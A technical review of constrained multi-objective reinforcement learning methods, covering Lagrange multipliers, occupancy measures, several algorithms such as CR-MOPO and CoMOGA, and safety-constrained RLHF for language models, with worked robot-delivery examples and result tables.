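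Interference can arise even in a deterministic environment. In another test, Vamplew, Watkins and colleagues made two later actions score equally but produce different reward vectors. A learner that chose between them at random stored an average of the two vectors for the preceding state and often made the wrong choice there. Always breaking ties in favour of the lower-numbered action reduced wrong trials by 1,493, or almost 30 per cent of all trials. Favouring the higher-numbered action reduced them by 1,385, so most of the improvement came from breaking ties consistently.

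Exact ties under TLO are less dangerous in this respect, because if two tied actions both meet a threshold, their average does too. But early in training the estimates change, and the preferred action can switch between one that meets the threshold and one that doesn't. The preceding state then receives a mixture of their values. In the experiments, fixed tie-breaking reduced interference without eliminating it, and Vamplew, Watkins and colleagues suspect that such switching explains the remaining interference.

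#### Small errors near the threshold

Q-learning tends to overestimate values when it uses a neural network or another approximation. Adding the same amount to every value doesn't change which action has the highest weighted sum, but under TLO it can make an infeasible policy appear to meet the threshold.

Vamplew, Watkins and colleagues measured this effect on a version of Deep Sea Treasure with ten good policies. They gave the learner the true values plus a fixed error and had it choose a policy 1,000 times, changing the time threshold or the weights for each choice. Weighted sums made no mistakes, but TLO made many even when the error was very small, and almost all of its choices became wrong as the error grew.

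In one case, the limit was 13 time steps and a policy collected treasure worth 18.5 in 14 steps. With an error of 2.5 in each value, the policy appeared to take 11.5 steps and moved from eighth place to first. The learner would have chosen it for its treasure even though it broke the time limit. Because TLO maximises the remaining objective among all policies that appear to meet the threshold, it favours policies that narrowly break the limit when doing so brings a better return.

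## How do constrained algorithms search for trade-offs among feasible policies?

TLQ fails because it tests one action at a time. Most constrained algorithms apply the limit to the whole policy instead, using the fact that a policy's average costs and rewards depend only on how often it takes each action in each state.

### Occupancy measures

The *occupancy measure* of a policy records these frequencies, with later steps discounted:

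$$\rho^\pi(s,a) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \Pr\nolimits_\pi[s_t = s,\ a_t = a].$$

In *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (2026), every value is a sum, $V_i^\pi = \sum_{s,a} \rho^\pi(s,a)\, r_i(s,a)$, and so is every expected total cost.

Suppose the robot can either wait at the start or go straight to the depot, where the episode ends, and $\gamma = 0.9$. Let $x$ be the occupancy of waiting and $y$ the occupancy of going. The robot begins at the start once and is there again after every wait, so $x + y = 1 + 0.9x$, which gives $y = 1 - 0.1x$. If the robot always waits, $x = 10$ and $y = 0$. If it chooses by a fair coin toss each time, $x = y \approx 0.91$. The constraint $y \ge 0.8$ limits $x$ to at most 2, so the robot can wait for a while but not forever. Unlike TLQ's goal values, $y$ describes what the robot actually does.

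In general, the frequencies must balance in every state $s'$:

$$\sum_{a} \rho(s',a) = \mu_0(s') + \gamma \sum_{s,a} P(s,a,s')\,\rho(s,a),$$

where $\mu_0(s')$ is the probability of starting in $s'$. Any nonnegative $\rho$ that satisfies these equations belongs to a policy, which takes action $a$ in state $s$ with probability $\rho(s,a)/\sum_{a'}\rho(s,a')$. An algorithm can therefore search over occupancy measures instead of policies. With a weighted sum of objectives and limits on expected total costs, everything in the problem is linear. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) writes such a problem as a linear program and recovers the policy from the solution.

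Linearity also means that, in a finite model where policies can randomise, the value vectors of feasible policies form a convex region with flat sides. Every point on the feasible front is therefore optimal for some choice of weights, and a learner can trace the front by solving one constrained problem for each weighting. However, when a point in the middle of a flat side is optimal, the corners of that side are equally good.

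The linear program needs the transition probabilities and one variable for each state-action pair. A robot that steers by camera has far too many states for this. Algorithms for such tasks adjust the policy directly, so they need another way to enforce the limits.

### Lagrange multipliers

The oldest and most common way is to give each constraint a penalty weight, its *Lagrange multiplier* $\lambda_j \ge 0$. Let $C_j^\pi$ be the expected total cost and $d_j$ its limit. The algorithm works with

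$$L(\pi, \lambda) = \sum_i w_i V_i^\pi - \sum_j \lambda_j \left(C_j^\pi - d_j\right).$$

For fixed multipliers, finding the best policy is an ordinary learning problem with the costs subtracted from the reward. A fixed penalty would have all the problems of choosing its size, but here the algorithm adjusts it:

$$\lambda_j \leftarrow \max\left(0,\ \lambda_j + \eta\,(C_j^\pi - d_j)\right),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. The multiplier rises while the policy violates the constraint and otherwise falls. *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) alternates between this update and an update of the policy.

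Suppose only energy matters, the robot can stay put or take the direct route for 4 units, and the operator tolerates missing 10 per cent of deliveries. Including the penalty, staying put costs $\lambda$ and the direct route costs 4. With $\eta = 3$ and a multiplier that starts at zero, the updates are:

| Multiplier | Best policy | Missed deliveries | Next multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Stay put | 100% | 0 + 3 × 0.9 = 2.7 |
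| 2.7 | Stay put | 100% | 2.7 + 3 × 0.9 = 5.4 |
| 5.4 | Direct route | 0% | 5.4 − 3 × 0.1 = 5.1 |
| 5.1 | Direct route | 0% | 4.8 |
| 4.8 | Direct route | 0% | 4.5 |
| 4.5 | Direct route | 0% | 4.2 |
| 4.2 | Direct route | 0% | 3.9 |
| 3.9 | Stay put | 100% | 6.6 |

The multiplier then falls from 6.6 in steps of 0.3 until it is back at 3.9, and the cycle repeats. The robot always delivers in nine out of ten updates and never delivers in the tenth. Averaged over a cycle, it misses exactly 10 per cent of deliveries and uses 3.6 units of energy, the lowest energy use of any feasible policy. But no single policy in the cycle achieves this. An operator who stops training at a random moment and keeps the latest policy has a one in ten chance of getting a robot that never delivers. To get the average performance, the operator has to save the policies and draw one at random for each episode.

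Smoothing the robot's choice removes the cycle. Suppose the robot stays put with probability $1/(1 + e^{(\lambda-4)/0.5})$ instead of always choosing the option that scores better at the current multiplier. The same updates then settle at a multiplier of about 5.1, and the final policy stays put 10 per cent of the time. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) proves that the final policy converges in a related setting, where language models are trained on several objectives with a penalty for moving away from a reference policy.

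#### Why the proofs need room to spare

Multipliers lead to the right answer if the problem has *strong duality*, meaning that the lowest value of $\max_\pi L(\pi,\lambda)$ over all multipliers equals the value of the best feasible policy. In the robot example, strong duality fails if the robot must follow one fixed plan, because its best feasible cost is 4 but the best multiplier gives 3.6. Allowing the robot to randomise closes the gap. *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) notes that strong duality holds under the Slater condition if the available policies include every Markovian policy (every rule based on the current state alone). A neural network can represent only some of these policies, so in practice the result holds approximately at best.

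The Slater condition also limits how large the multipliers can get, which is why *Constrained Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via Approximate Lower-Level Responses* (2026) assumes it. Let $V^*$ be the best feasible value, and suppose a policy $\bar\pi$ meets the constraint by a margin $\xi$. At the optimal multiplier $\lambda^*$ no policy has a higher $L$ than $V^*$, and $\bar\pi$ has at least $V^{\bar\pi} + \lambda^*\xi$, so

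$$\lambda^* \le \frac{V^* - V^{\bar\pi}}{\xi}.$$

For the robot, $V^*$ is −3.6, and the direct route has a value of −4 and a margin of 0.1. The bound is $0.4/0.1 = 4$, which equals the exact multiplier here. An algorithm can use such a bound to cap its multipliers, as *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (2025) does for several constraints at once.

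If the limit is zero, there is no margin below it, so the update can never lower the multiplier. This does no harm in the simple example, because the robot always delivers once the multiplier passes 4, and the multiplier then stops rising. But a policy that keeps some randomness for exploration may still miss one delivery in a thousand. Its multiplier then never stops rising, and the penalty eventually far outweighs energy and wear.

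#### One price for risk

Multipliers also solve the two-leg delivery on which TLQ failed. The robot had to arrive 90 per cent of the time, and the best plan was to take the short route on the first leg and the long route on the second. If the multiplier is 20, each percentage point of arrival probability is worth 0.2 units of energy. The long route raises the chance of arrival by 10 percentage points on either leg, which is worth 2 units. It uses 4 extra units on the first leg but only 1 on the second, so the robot takes it only on the second.

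Any multiplier between about 11 and 40 gives the same plan. The multiplier gives each unit of risk the same weight everywhere, so the robot reduces risk where doing so sacrifices the least performance.

### LP3 learns the preference

Huang and colleagues call their framework for learning which preference meets the constraints LP3 (Learning Preferences and Policies in Parallel). They note that it includes the Lagrangian method as a special case. This is because dividing the objective by $1+\lambda$ turns a multiplier of $\lambda$ on a single cost into weights of $1/(1+\lambda)$ on the reward and $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$ on the cost. At the robot's multiplier of 4, the weights are 0.2 on energy and 0.8 on missed deliveries.

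LP3 leaves open how the policy uses the preference. One version builds on MO-MPO, a multiobjective algorithm that Abdolmaleki and others published in 2020. For each objective $k$, MO-MPO works out a better distribution over actions,

$$q_k(a \mid s) \propto \pi(a \mid s)\, \exp\left(Q_k(s,a)/\tau_k\right),$$

and sets $\tau_k$ so that $q_k$ differs from the current policy by at most $\epsilon_k$. (The measure of difference is the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence.) The policy then learns to imitate all the $q_k$ together. A larger $\epsilon_k$ gives objective $k$ more influence, and multiplying its reward by 100 changes nothing, because $\epsilon_k$ limits the change in the policy. The designer's choice of units therefore no longer matters.

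Gu, Sel and colleagues (2025), who developed a rival method, write in *Safe and Balanced* that LP3 has no proof that it converges or that its constraint violations stay small. They also criticise its heavy reliance on estimated action values.

### CR-MOPO switches between improving and correcting

Gu and colleagues' own method, CR-MOPO, has no multipliers. Methods of this kind are called *primal*. In each round, it estimates the value of every objective and the cost of every constraint under the current policy, and then does one of two things:

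- If every estimated cost is at most its limit $c_i$ plus a tolerance $\varepsilon$, it saves the policy and takes a step that improves the objectives.
- Otherwise, it picks any constraint that exceeds this level and takes a step that lowers its cost, ignoring the objectives.

At the end, it returns one of the saved policies, chosen at random.

The step that improves the objectives has to deal with *conflicting gradients*. Suppose a policy has two parameters, and the gradients of two objectives are $g_1 = (10, 0)$ and $g_2 = (-1, 1)$. Their average is $(4.5, 0.5)$. Moving in this direction makes the second objective worse, since $-4.5 + 0.5 = -4$, because the first gradient is so much larger. CR-MOPO instead looks for the direction $d$ that does the most for whichever objective gains least:

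$$\max_d \min_i \left\{ \xi_i\, g_i^\top d - \frac{\psi_1}{2}\, d^\top F d - \frac{\psi_2}{2}\, \|d - v_0\|^2 \right\}.$$

Here $\xi_i$ is the operator's weight on objective $i$, and $v_0$ is the weighted average gradient. The term with $F$ discourages large changes in the policy, and the last term keeps $d$ close to $v_0$. If $\psi_2$ is very large, $d$ is nearly equal to $v_0$ and has the same conflicts between objectives.

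#### What the guarantee allows

Gu and colleagues prove their result for the *tabular* case, where the policy has a separate parameter for every state and action. After $T$ rounds, the returned policy exceeds each limit by at most $\varepsilon$ on average, where $\varepsilon$ is proportional to

$$\frac{m\sqrt{|S||A|}}{(1-\gamma)^2\sqrt{T}}$$

for $m$ objectives, $|S|$ states and $|A|$ actions. Four times as many rounds halve the tolerance. Raising $\gamma$ from 0.9 to 0.99 makes it 100 times larger, which takes 10,000 times as many rounds to offset.

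The policy is therefore nearly feasible, which may not be enough when the constraint is hard. If the limit on missed deliveries is 10 per cent and the tolerance is 2 percentage points, the method saves a policy that misses 11.5 per cent of deliveries. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that the method may favour policies near the boundary and suggest a stricter threshold. A limit of 8 per cent would offset the tolerance in this example, but it helps only if some policy can meet it.

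The theorem's guarantee on the objectives bounds the gap between the returned policy and an optimal one only under the weighting that makes the gap smallest, which may put all the weight on one objective. For example, suppose a badly driven direct route uses 4 units of energy and causes 60 units of wear, while the ordinary direct route causes 6 units of wear. No policy that always arrives uses less than 4 units of energy, so the badly driven route has a gap of zero. The theorem therefore rules out policies that another feasible policy clearly beats on every objective, but it doesn't ensure that the returned policy is close to optimal under the operator's weights.

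#### Tests on simulated robots

Gu and colleagues tested neural networks on simulated robots from the MuJoCo physics engine. They compared CR-MOPO with LP3 on two tasks at a cost limit of 1.5. On the walker, CR-MOPO earned over 600 for moving and 800 for height, while LP3 earned roughly 250 and 800. On the humanoid, CR-MOPO earned about 600 for moving left and at least 400 for moving forward, while LP3 earned about 400 and 300.

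In most of the benchmark tasks, the policy trained for 40 epochs before the algorithm began correcting violations. This delay is reasonable in a simulator but would be unacceptable on a real robot if a violation could cause damage.

Adding the constrained cost as another objective, while keeping the constraint, improved both reward and safety over the original algorithm on a simulated cheetah with a cost limit of 0.005. The paper attributes this to the policy staying further inside the feasible region, so the algorithm switches less often between improving the objectives and correcting constraint violations.

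### CoMOGA turns objectives into constraints

Kim, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Conflict-Averse Gradient Aggregation for Constrained Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, deal with conflicting gradients by requiring every objective to improve. Their method, CoMOGA, looks for the smallest change $\Delta$ in the policy's parameters that satisfies

$$g_i^\top \Delta \ge \omega_i e_i \ \text{ for every objective } i, \qquad C_k + b_k^\top \Delta \le d_k \ \text{ for every constraint } k.$$

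Here $\omega_i$ is the operator's weight on objective $i$, $e_i$ is the largest gain in objective $i$ that a step of the permitted size could produce, and $b_k$ is the gradient of cost $C_k$. If the solution is longer than the permitted step, the method shortens it.

With the same gradients $(10, 0)$ and $(-1, 1)$, equal weights and a maximum step length of 0.1, the largest possible gains are $0.1 \times 10 = 1$ and $0.1 \times 1.41 = 0.141$. For a change $\Delta = (x, y)$, the requirements are $10x \ge 0.5$ and $y - x \ge 0.071$, and the smallest change that meets both is $(0.05, 0.121)$. Its length is 0.131, so it is shortened to 0.1, giving $(0.038, 0.092)$, which still improves both objectives, by about 0.38 and 0.054. As with MO-MPO, the scale of a reward makes no difference, because multiplying a reward by 100 multiplies both sides of its inequality by 100.

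If the current policy violates a constraint, CoMOGA ignores the objectives and solves only for the constraints. Like CR-MOPO, it corrects violations after they happen.

Kim and colleagues produce a whole front by training a *universal policy*, a single network that takes the weights $\omega$ as an input. They compute a separate update for each of many sampled values of $\omega$, then train the network to match the updated policies. The operator can then change the weights without retraining.

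#### A proof for one preference at a time

For finite states and actions, Kim and colleagues prove that a slightly modified CoMOGA converges to a policy on the feasible front. They assume the Slater condition and step sizes that shrink at a suitable rate. The proof covers updates to a policy for one fixed preference, but not the step that merges many policies into one network. Merging could cause a policy that just meets its limit to exceed it.

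Kim and colleagues acknowledge that when no objective may get worse, the trained policies may cover only a narrow part of the front. Suppose the delivery robot starts with the long detour, at 8 units of energy and 5 of wear. A method that never makes either objective worse can lead it to the detour at (7, 3), or to a mixture that takes the direct route up to two thirds of the time. It can't lead to the direct route alone, even if the operator cares only about energy, because that route causes 6 units of wear.

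#### Tests on walking and navigation

Kim and colleagues tested CoMOGA on simulated two-legged and four-legged robots. The objectives were to follow speed commands and save energy, and the three constraints covered balance, body height and the timing of footsteps. CoMOGA met all three constraints and had the largest hypervolume on both robots. LP3 did about as well on the four-legged robot but worse on the two-legged one, which is harder to balance.

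On four navigation tasks from the Safety Gymnasium benchmark, CoMOGA again met every constraint and had the largest hypervolume, while LP3 broke a constraint in at least one task. Kim and colleagues added multipliers to CAPQL, and this version met the constraints but performed poorly on the single-robot tasks. The plotted results are averages over five training runs, so a curve below the limit doesn't show that every run or every preference was feasible.

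They then replaced one part of CoMOGA at a time. The costs became unstable when multipliers handled the constraints. When they instead used a plain weighted sum to combine the objectives, the costs remained stable but the hypervolume fell. In an earlier version of the paper, Kim and colleagues combined multipliers with CAGrad, another method for avoiding conflicting gradients, and this combination violated a constraint on the four-legged robot. These comparisons are the most useful evidence in the paper because they separate the effect of the multipliers from the rest of the design, though the results may still partly reflect how well the researchers tuned the multipliers.

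*Stage-Wise Reward Shaping for Acrobatic Robots* (2024) simplifies CoMOGA into a method called CoMOPPO, which learns a single policy.

### Improving the worst-off objective

An operator who wants one policy but has no weights in mind can ask for the best result on whichever objective does worst. Park, Nam and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Max-Min Criterion*, solve

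$$\max_\pi \min_k V_k^\pi \quad \text{subject to limits on other expected totals.}$$

If the delivery robot must always arrive, the solution is to take the direct route in two thirds of episodes and the detour in the rest, so the energy and wear costs are both 5. If it may miss 10 per cent of deliveries, it stays put in 10 per cent of episodes, takes the direct route in 60 per cent and the detour in 30 per cent, and both costs fall to 4.5.

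The minimum has a kink wherever two objectives are equal, which causes trouble for methods that follow gradients. Park and colleagues avoid it by writing the problem over occupancy measures and solving a related problem, in which the algorithm learns the weights on the objectives together with the multipliers on the constraints. Each round has two parts:

1. With the weights and multipliers fixed, the algorithm learns a policy for the combined reward. A bonus of size $\beta$ for randomness makes the best policy unique.
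2. It subtracts a step size times each objective's value from that objective's weight, then adjusts the weights so that they are nonnegative and add up to 1. It updates the multipliers in the usual way.

Suppose the weights are (0.5, 0.5), the step size is 0.05, and the current policy always takes the direct route, with values of −4 and −6. Subtracting 0.05 times each value from its weight gives (0.7, 0.8), and subtracting 0.25 from each result makes the weights sum to 1 again. The new weights are (0.45, 0.55), so wear, the objective with the worse value, counts for more in the next round.

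#### Fast convergence, with large constants

In finite models, Park and colleagues prove that the weights and multipliers approach their best values geometrically, up to an error that depends on how accurately the algorithm solves the first part of each round. They assume the Slater condition and that the objectives and constraints don't duplicate one another in a certain technical sense. The bonus for randomness changes the best achievable result by at most $\beta \log|A|/(1-\gamma)$.

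The constants are less encouraging. The proof uses a step size of $1/\alpha$, where

$$\alpha = \frac{1}{\beta(1-\gamma)} \sum_i \left(\frac{r_i^{\max}}{1-\gamma}\right)^2.$$

The step size is 0.00001 with two objectives, one constraint, rewards of at most 1, $\beta = 0.03$ and $\gamma = 0.9$. At $\gamma = 0.99$, it is a thousand times smaller. A smaller $\beta$ brings the answer closer to the solution of the original problem but slows the algorithm even more.

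On small random problems, where a linear program gives the exact answer, the average error was 0.004 at $\beta = 0.03$. It was higher at both $\beta = 0.1$ (0.061) and $\beta = 0.001$ (0.021). Leaving out the constraint gave an error of 0.325, and maximising the average objective instead of the worst gave 0.657.

#### Heating, walking and traffic lights

Park and colleagues also trained neural networks to heat a simulated building with 23 zones. The objectives were the comfort of the bottom, middle and top floors, and the limit on power use was 180.

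| Method | Power use | Comfort of the worst-off floors |
|---|---|---|
| Constrained max-min | 178.7 | 639.8 |
| The same, with fixed weights | 178.1 | 626.7 |
| The same, with fixed multipliers | 200.7 | 653.5 |
| Average comfort, with multipliers | 171.4 | 620.9 |
| Average comfort, no constraint | 203.7 | 641.5 |
| ARAM, an unconstrained max-min method | 276.9 | 664.3 |

Every method that scored higher on comfort than constrained max-min used too much power. In two other tasks, every method that scored higher than constrained max-min on the worst objective also exceeded the task's limit. In one, a simulated four-legged robot had to move quickly in two directions with an energy limit of 50. In the other, the algorithm controlled the traffic lights at a junction with 16 lanes, each with its own waiting time, under a limit of 70,000 on carbon dioxide emissions.

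These figures are averages over five runs. In the building, the average was less than 1 per cent below the limit, so individual runs may well have exceeded it. On the walking task, energy use averaged only 28.3, well below the limit of 50. The method may have moved more slowly than the limit required, since the unconstrained methods moved faster by using more energy.

### C-MORL uses constraints to explore

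Liu and colleagues use the thresholds in *C-MORL* to extend an ordinary Pareto front, and they state that they don't aim to solve a constrained problem for a particular preference. The algorithm starts each extension from a policy in one of the emptiest parts of the front and, for one objective $l$ at a time, solves

$$\max_\pi V_l^\pi \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_i^\pi \ge \beta\, V_i^{\text{previous}} \ \text{ for every } i \ne l.$$

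In this formula, $\beta$ is a fraction such as 0.9. The thresholds change with the policy, so they don't keep returns above any fixed level. If an objective falls by the full 10 per cent at each of ten steps, it ends at about 35 per cent of its original value. The rule also works only when returns are positive. The direct route has an energy return of −4, and 0.9 times that is −3.6, so the route fails its own threshold.

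To solve each step, Liu and colleagues add $\log(V_i^\pi - \beta V_i^{\text{previous}})/t$ to the reward for each threshold. This term falls without limit as an objective approaches its threshold, so it acts as a barrier. They prove that, with $n$ objectives, the barrier changes the optimal value by at most $(n-1)/t$ if the optimal policy is strictly feasible. For nine objectives and $t = 20$, this bound is 0.4.

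*C-MORL* had the largest hypervolume on all ten benchmark tasks and the highest expected utility on nine. On a building task with nine objectives, three of the competing methods failed to finish within 100 hours. *C-MORL* therefore explores trade-offs well, but none of the tasks had a hard constraint. An operator could add a fixed limit to every problem that *C-MORL* solves, and the same search would then fill gaps in the feasible front.

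### The guarantees side by side

| Method | Result | Constraint | What is proved | Needs a strictly feasible policy | Violations in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LP3 | One policy or a set | Limits on expected costs | No convergence proof | No proof to need it | Yes |
| CR-MOPO | One policy | Limits on expected total costs | Nearly feasible, and no feasible policy clearly better on every objective (tabular) | No | Yes, corrected afterwards |
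| CoMOGA | One network for all preferences | Limits on expected total costs | Convergence to the feasible front for one preference (tabular) | Yes | Yes, corrected afterwards |
| Constrained max-min | One policy | Limits on expected totals | Weights and multipliers converge (finite models) | Yes | Yes |
| *C-MORL* | A set of policies | Moving thresholds on the objectives | A bound on the error from the barrier | Yes | No fixed limit to violate |

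The first four methods limit averages over episodes, so a single episode can still exceed the limit unless the limit is zero. None of them keeps every policy feasible during training.

If a delivery robot must arrive every time, its limit on missed deliveries is zero, so the proofs for CoMOGA and constrained max-min don't apply. The proof for CR-MOPO does apply, because it assumes only that a feasible policy exists. But after any finite amount of training, the proof allows the robot to miss a small share of its deliveries. That share approaches zero as training continues.

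## What does a limit on average cost leave unprotected?

A policy can satisfy a limit on expected total cost and still exceed it by a wide margin in some episodes. Suppose a learner can choose between a safe policy, which earns a reward of 1 at no cost, and a risky one, which earns 10 at a cost of 1, and the limit on expected cost is 0.1. If the learner takes the risky policy in a fraction $p$ of episodes, its average reward is $1 + 9p$ and its average cost is $p$. The best choice within the limit is $p = 0.1$, which earns an average reward of 1.9. One episode in ten then costs ten times the limit, and if a cost of 1 represents a collision, the optimal policy collides in each of those episodes.

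The limit still gives some protection if costs cannot be negative. By Markov's inequality, an average cost of at most $d$ means that at most a fraction $d/k$ of episodes can have a cost of $k$ or more. With a limit of 0.1, at most one episode in 1,000 can have a cost of 100 or more. If costs can be negative, this bound no longer holds, because a negative cost in one episode can offset a high cost in another.

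### Why the best policy may have to randomise

In the example, the safe policy earns only 1 and the risky one is infeasible, so the learner has to mix them to earn 1.9. Altman's 1999 book on constrained decision processes covers the general result that if a finite model has $K$ limits on expected total cost and some policy satisfies them, some optimal policy randomises in at most $K$ states. With one limit, this policy takes a fixed action in every state except possibly one, where it randomises between two. With three limits, it might randomise between two actions in each of three states, or among four actions in one state.

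The number comes from the linear program over occupancy measures. A linear program with an optimal solution has one at a corner of the feasible region, where the number of positive variables is at most the number of equations and limits. This program has one balance equation for each state and one limit for each cost, so at most $|S| + K$ state-action pairs have a positive occupancy. Every state that the policy visits needs at least one such pair, which leaves at most $K$ extra actions. (States that the policy never visits are not counted.) A limit adds no extra action if the policy's cost is strictly below it.

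Two policies can have the same occupancy measure and still spread their costs very differently. Suppose a robot passes ten junctions on each trip, hurrying through a junction costs 1, and the limit is an average of 1 per trip. One policy is to hurry through all ten junctions on a tenth of trips, which then cost 10 each, and through none on the rest. Another is to decide separately at each junction, hurrying with probability 0.1. Under this second policy, the robot hurries at least once on 65 per cent of trips, but more than four times on only 0.16 per cent. If hurrying doesn't affect what happens next, any limit on expected totals that allows one policy also allows the other.

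### Guarantees for a mixture of policies

Some algorithms have guarantees only for a mixture of the policies they produce during training. In *Reinforcement Learning with Convex Constraints*, Miryoosefi, Brantley and colleagues (2019) measure several quantities at each step, such as distance travelled and whether the agent hits a rock. They look for a policy for which the expected discounted totals of these quantities lie in a convex target set $\mathcal{C}$. In each round, their algorithm, ApproPO, combines the quantities into one weighted reward, finds a policy that does well on it, and adjusts the weights for the next round. The result is a *mixed policy*, which draws one of these policies at random before each episode and follows it to the end.

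After $T$ rounds, the distance between the mixed policy's expected totals and the target set is at most

$$\text{smallest possible distance} + \frac{1}{\sqrt T}\left(\frac{B}{1-\gamma} + \epsilon_1\right) + \epsilon_0 + 2\epsilon_1.$$

This version of the theorem assumes that the target set is a cone, and a second version covers other bounded convex sets. $B$ is the largest size of a single measurement, $\epsilon_0$ is how far each trained policy may fall short of the best, and $\epsilon_1$ is the error in estimating its totals. More rounds shrink the second term but not the last two. With $B = 1$, $\gamma = 0.99$ and no errors, the bound comes within 1 of the smallest possible distance after 10,000 rounds. The theorem gives no guarantee for the individual policies in the mixture.

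Miryoosefi and colleagues tested the algorithm on a grid where a simulated Mars rover had to reach a goal, with a limit of 0.2 on the discounted probability of hitting a rock. Averaged over 25 runs, the algorithm met the limit after about 8,000 steps and earned about as much reward as RCPO, a method based on Lagrange multipliers. A version with an extra constraint also spread the rover's visits more evenly over part of the grid, a requirement RCPO cannot enforce. A mixture suits this requirement well because different trips can cover different areas.

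#### Moving totes in a warehouse

A mixture of policies is harder to justify when each policy affects people at work. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Tote Allocation* (Sengupta, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies how to free up space in a warehouse by moving items between containers called totes. For each tote, the policy decides whether to skip it or send it to a human or robotic station, and whether to empty or fill it there. The objective is to empty as many totes per hour as possible. Four constraints limit the number of larger totes on the floor, the ratio of totes being emptied to totes being filled, the load on the human stations, and the load on the robotic stations.

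Training uses Lagrange multipliers, and the proof covers only the average over all rounds. Sengupta and colleagues warn that this average can look feasible even when none of its policies is feasible. In their example, one policy strays into danger on the left and another on the right, and the deviations cancel out in the average.

In practice, training often produced single policies that satisfied all four constraints, and this happened consistently across 20 random seeds. The researchers compare one of them with a policy trained without constraints and with random actions. A positive slack in the table means room to spare, and a negative one means a violation:

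| | Constrained policy | Unconstrained policy | Random actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Totes emptied per hour | 20.52 | 61.81 | 9.19 |
| Slack on larger totes | 362.62 | 370.62 | 359.15 |
| Slack on emptying-to-filling ratio | 10.81 | −0.37 | 0.49 |
| Slack on human stations | 83.21 | −563.23 | −32.99 |
| Slack on robotic stations | 258.23 | 743.68 | 571.01 |

The unconstrained policy empties three times as many totes as the constrained one, mostly by overloading the human stations. If the warehouse ran the unconstrained policy in 12.8 per cent of episodes and the constrained one in the rest, it would still meet all four average limits, and output would rise to about 25.8 totes per hour. But each simulated episode lasts ten days, so workers would face severe overload for ten days at a time, and lighter periods would offset it only in the average.

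Sengupta and colleagues also propose a way to extract one policy from the mixture. They score each policy by its reward minus a penalty for violations, with no credit for slack, and pick the one with the highest score. They prove that its score is close to the best achievable, up to several error terms. But a policy with a good score can still be infeasible. Suppose training has produced the safe and risky policies from the first example, with a multiplier of 9. The risky policy exceeds the limit by 0.9 and scores $10 - 9 \times 0.9 = 1.9$, while the safe one scores 1, so the method returns the risky policy. One of the error terms also grows when the policies in the mixture offset one another, which is when an operator most needs the guarantee. It is safer to test each policy against the limits and discard those that fail.

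### Language models and the average reply

Developers of language models face the same problem. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a model learns to write replies that score well on a reward model, which imitates human judgements. The prompt is the state and the reply is the action. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) trains one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm. The harm score $C(x,y)$ of a reply $y$ to a prompt $x$ is positive if the reply is harmful and negative if it is harmless.

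"Safe RLHF" first states the goal as a condition on every reply, $C(x,y) \le 0$, where $C(x,y)$ is the cost of reply $y$ to prompt $x$. Because reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee this, the paper replaces it with a limit on the average cost, $\mathbb{E}[C(x,y)] \le -d$, where the designer chooses $d$ to control how often harmful replies occur. A Lagrange multiplier enforces the limit.

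Three rounds of training with the method reduced the share of replies that crowdworkers rated as harmful from 53.08 per cent to 2.45 per cent, though the condition the researchers started from would have allowed none. Not all of the reduction comes from the constraint, since the researchers also attacked the model between rounds to find new prompts for training.

#### Very safe replies can offset harmful ones

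Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call this problem *safety compensation*. If a model gives one reply with a cost of −10 and another with a cost of 5, its average cost is −2.5, which meets a limit of zero even though the second reply is unsafe. They also took a model that already met the average limit while nearly half of its replies were unsafe, and found that further training under that limit did not make it safer.

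Their method, RePO, penalises $\mathbb{E}[\max(C(x,y), 0)]$, so negative costs count as zero. In the example, this quantity is 2.5. The penalty weight rises whenever a training batch contains an unsafe reply, and it never falls. Peng and colleagues cap the weight to keep training under control, and once it reaches the cap it has the same limitations as any fixed penalty.

They compared the methods on two language models:

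| Model | Training | Average cost | Replies with cost of at most 0 | Replies that GPT-4 rated safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | Initial model | 6.24 | 43.99% | 23.74% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.58% | 51.16% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | −13.85 | 96.08% | 72.03% |
| Llama3.2-3B | Initial model | 7.51 | 41.59% | 21.98% |
| Llama3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.74% | 45.91% |
| Llama3.2-3B | RePO | −12.43 | 91.46% | 68.60% |

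With Safe RLHF, the average cost for Alpaca-7B was far below zero, but more than 9 per cent of replies still had a cost above zero. RePO did better on both models, but some replies were still unsafe. The GPT-4 ratings are a useful check because the cost model that produced the other figures also guided RePO's training. But they come from a partly different set of prompts, so the last two columns are not directly comparable.

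#### More confidence in the same average

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier et al., 2025) addresses the separate risk that the average cost in a sample may be lower than the true average. Its method, HC-RLHF, trains a model under a pessimistic limit and then tests it on separate prompts. It returns the model only if an upper confidence bound on the average cost is within the limit, and otherwise reports that it found no solution. Under the test's statistical assumptions, the probability of returning a model that breaks the average limit is at most $\delta$. In 30 trials with $\delta = 0.1$, HC-RLHF never returned such a model.

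A guarantee on average cost does not cover individual replies. Suppose half of a model's replies have a cost of −10 and half have a cost of 5. On 4,000 test prompts, the upper bound on the average would be about −2.35, so the model would pass a test with a limit of zero even though half its replies exceed that limit. The guarantee also assumes that users send the same mix of prompts as in the test, and Chittepu and colleagues note that harmful prompts may become more common after deployment.

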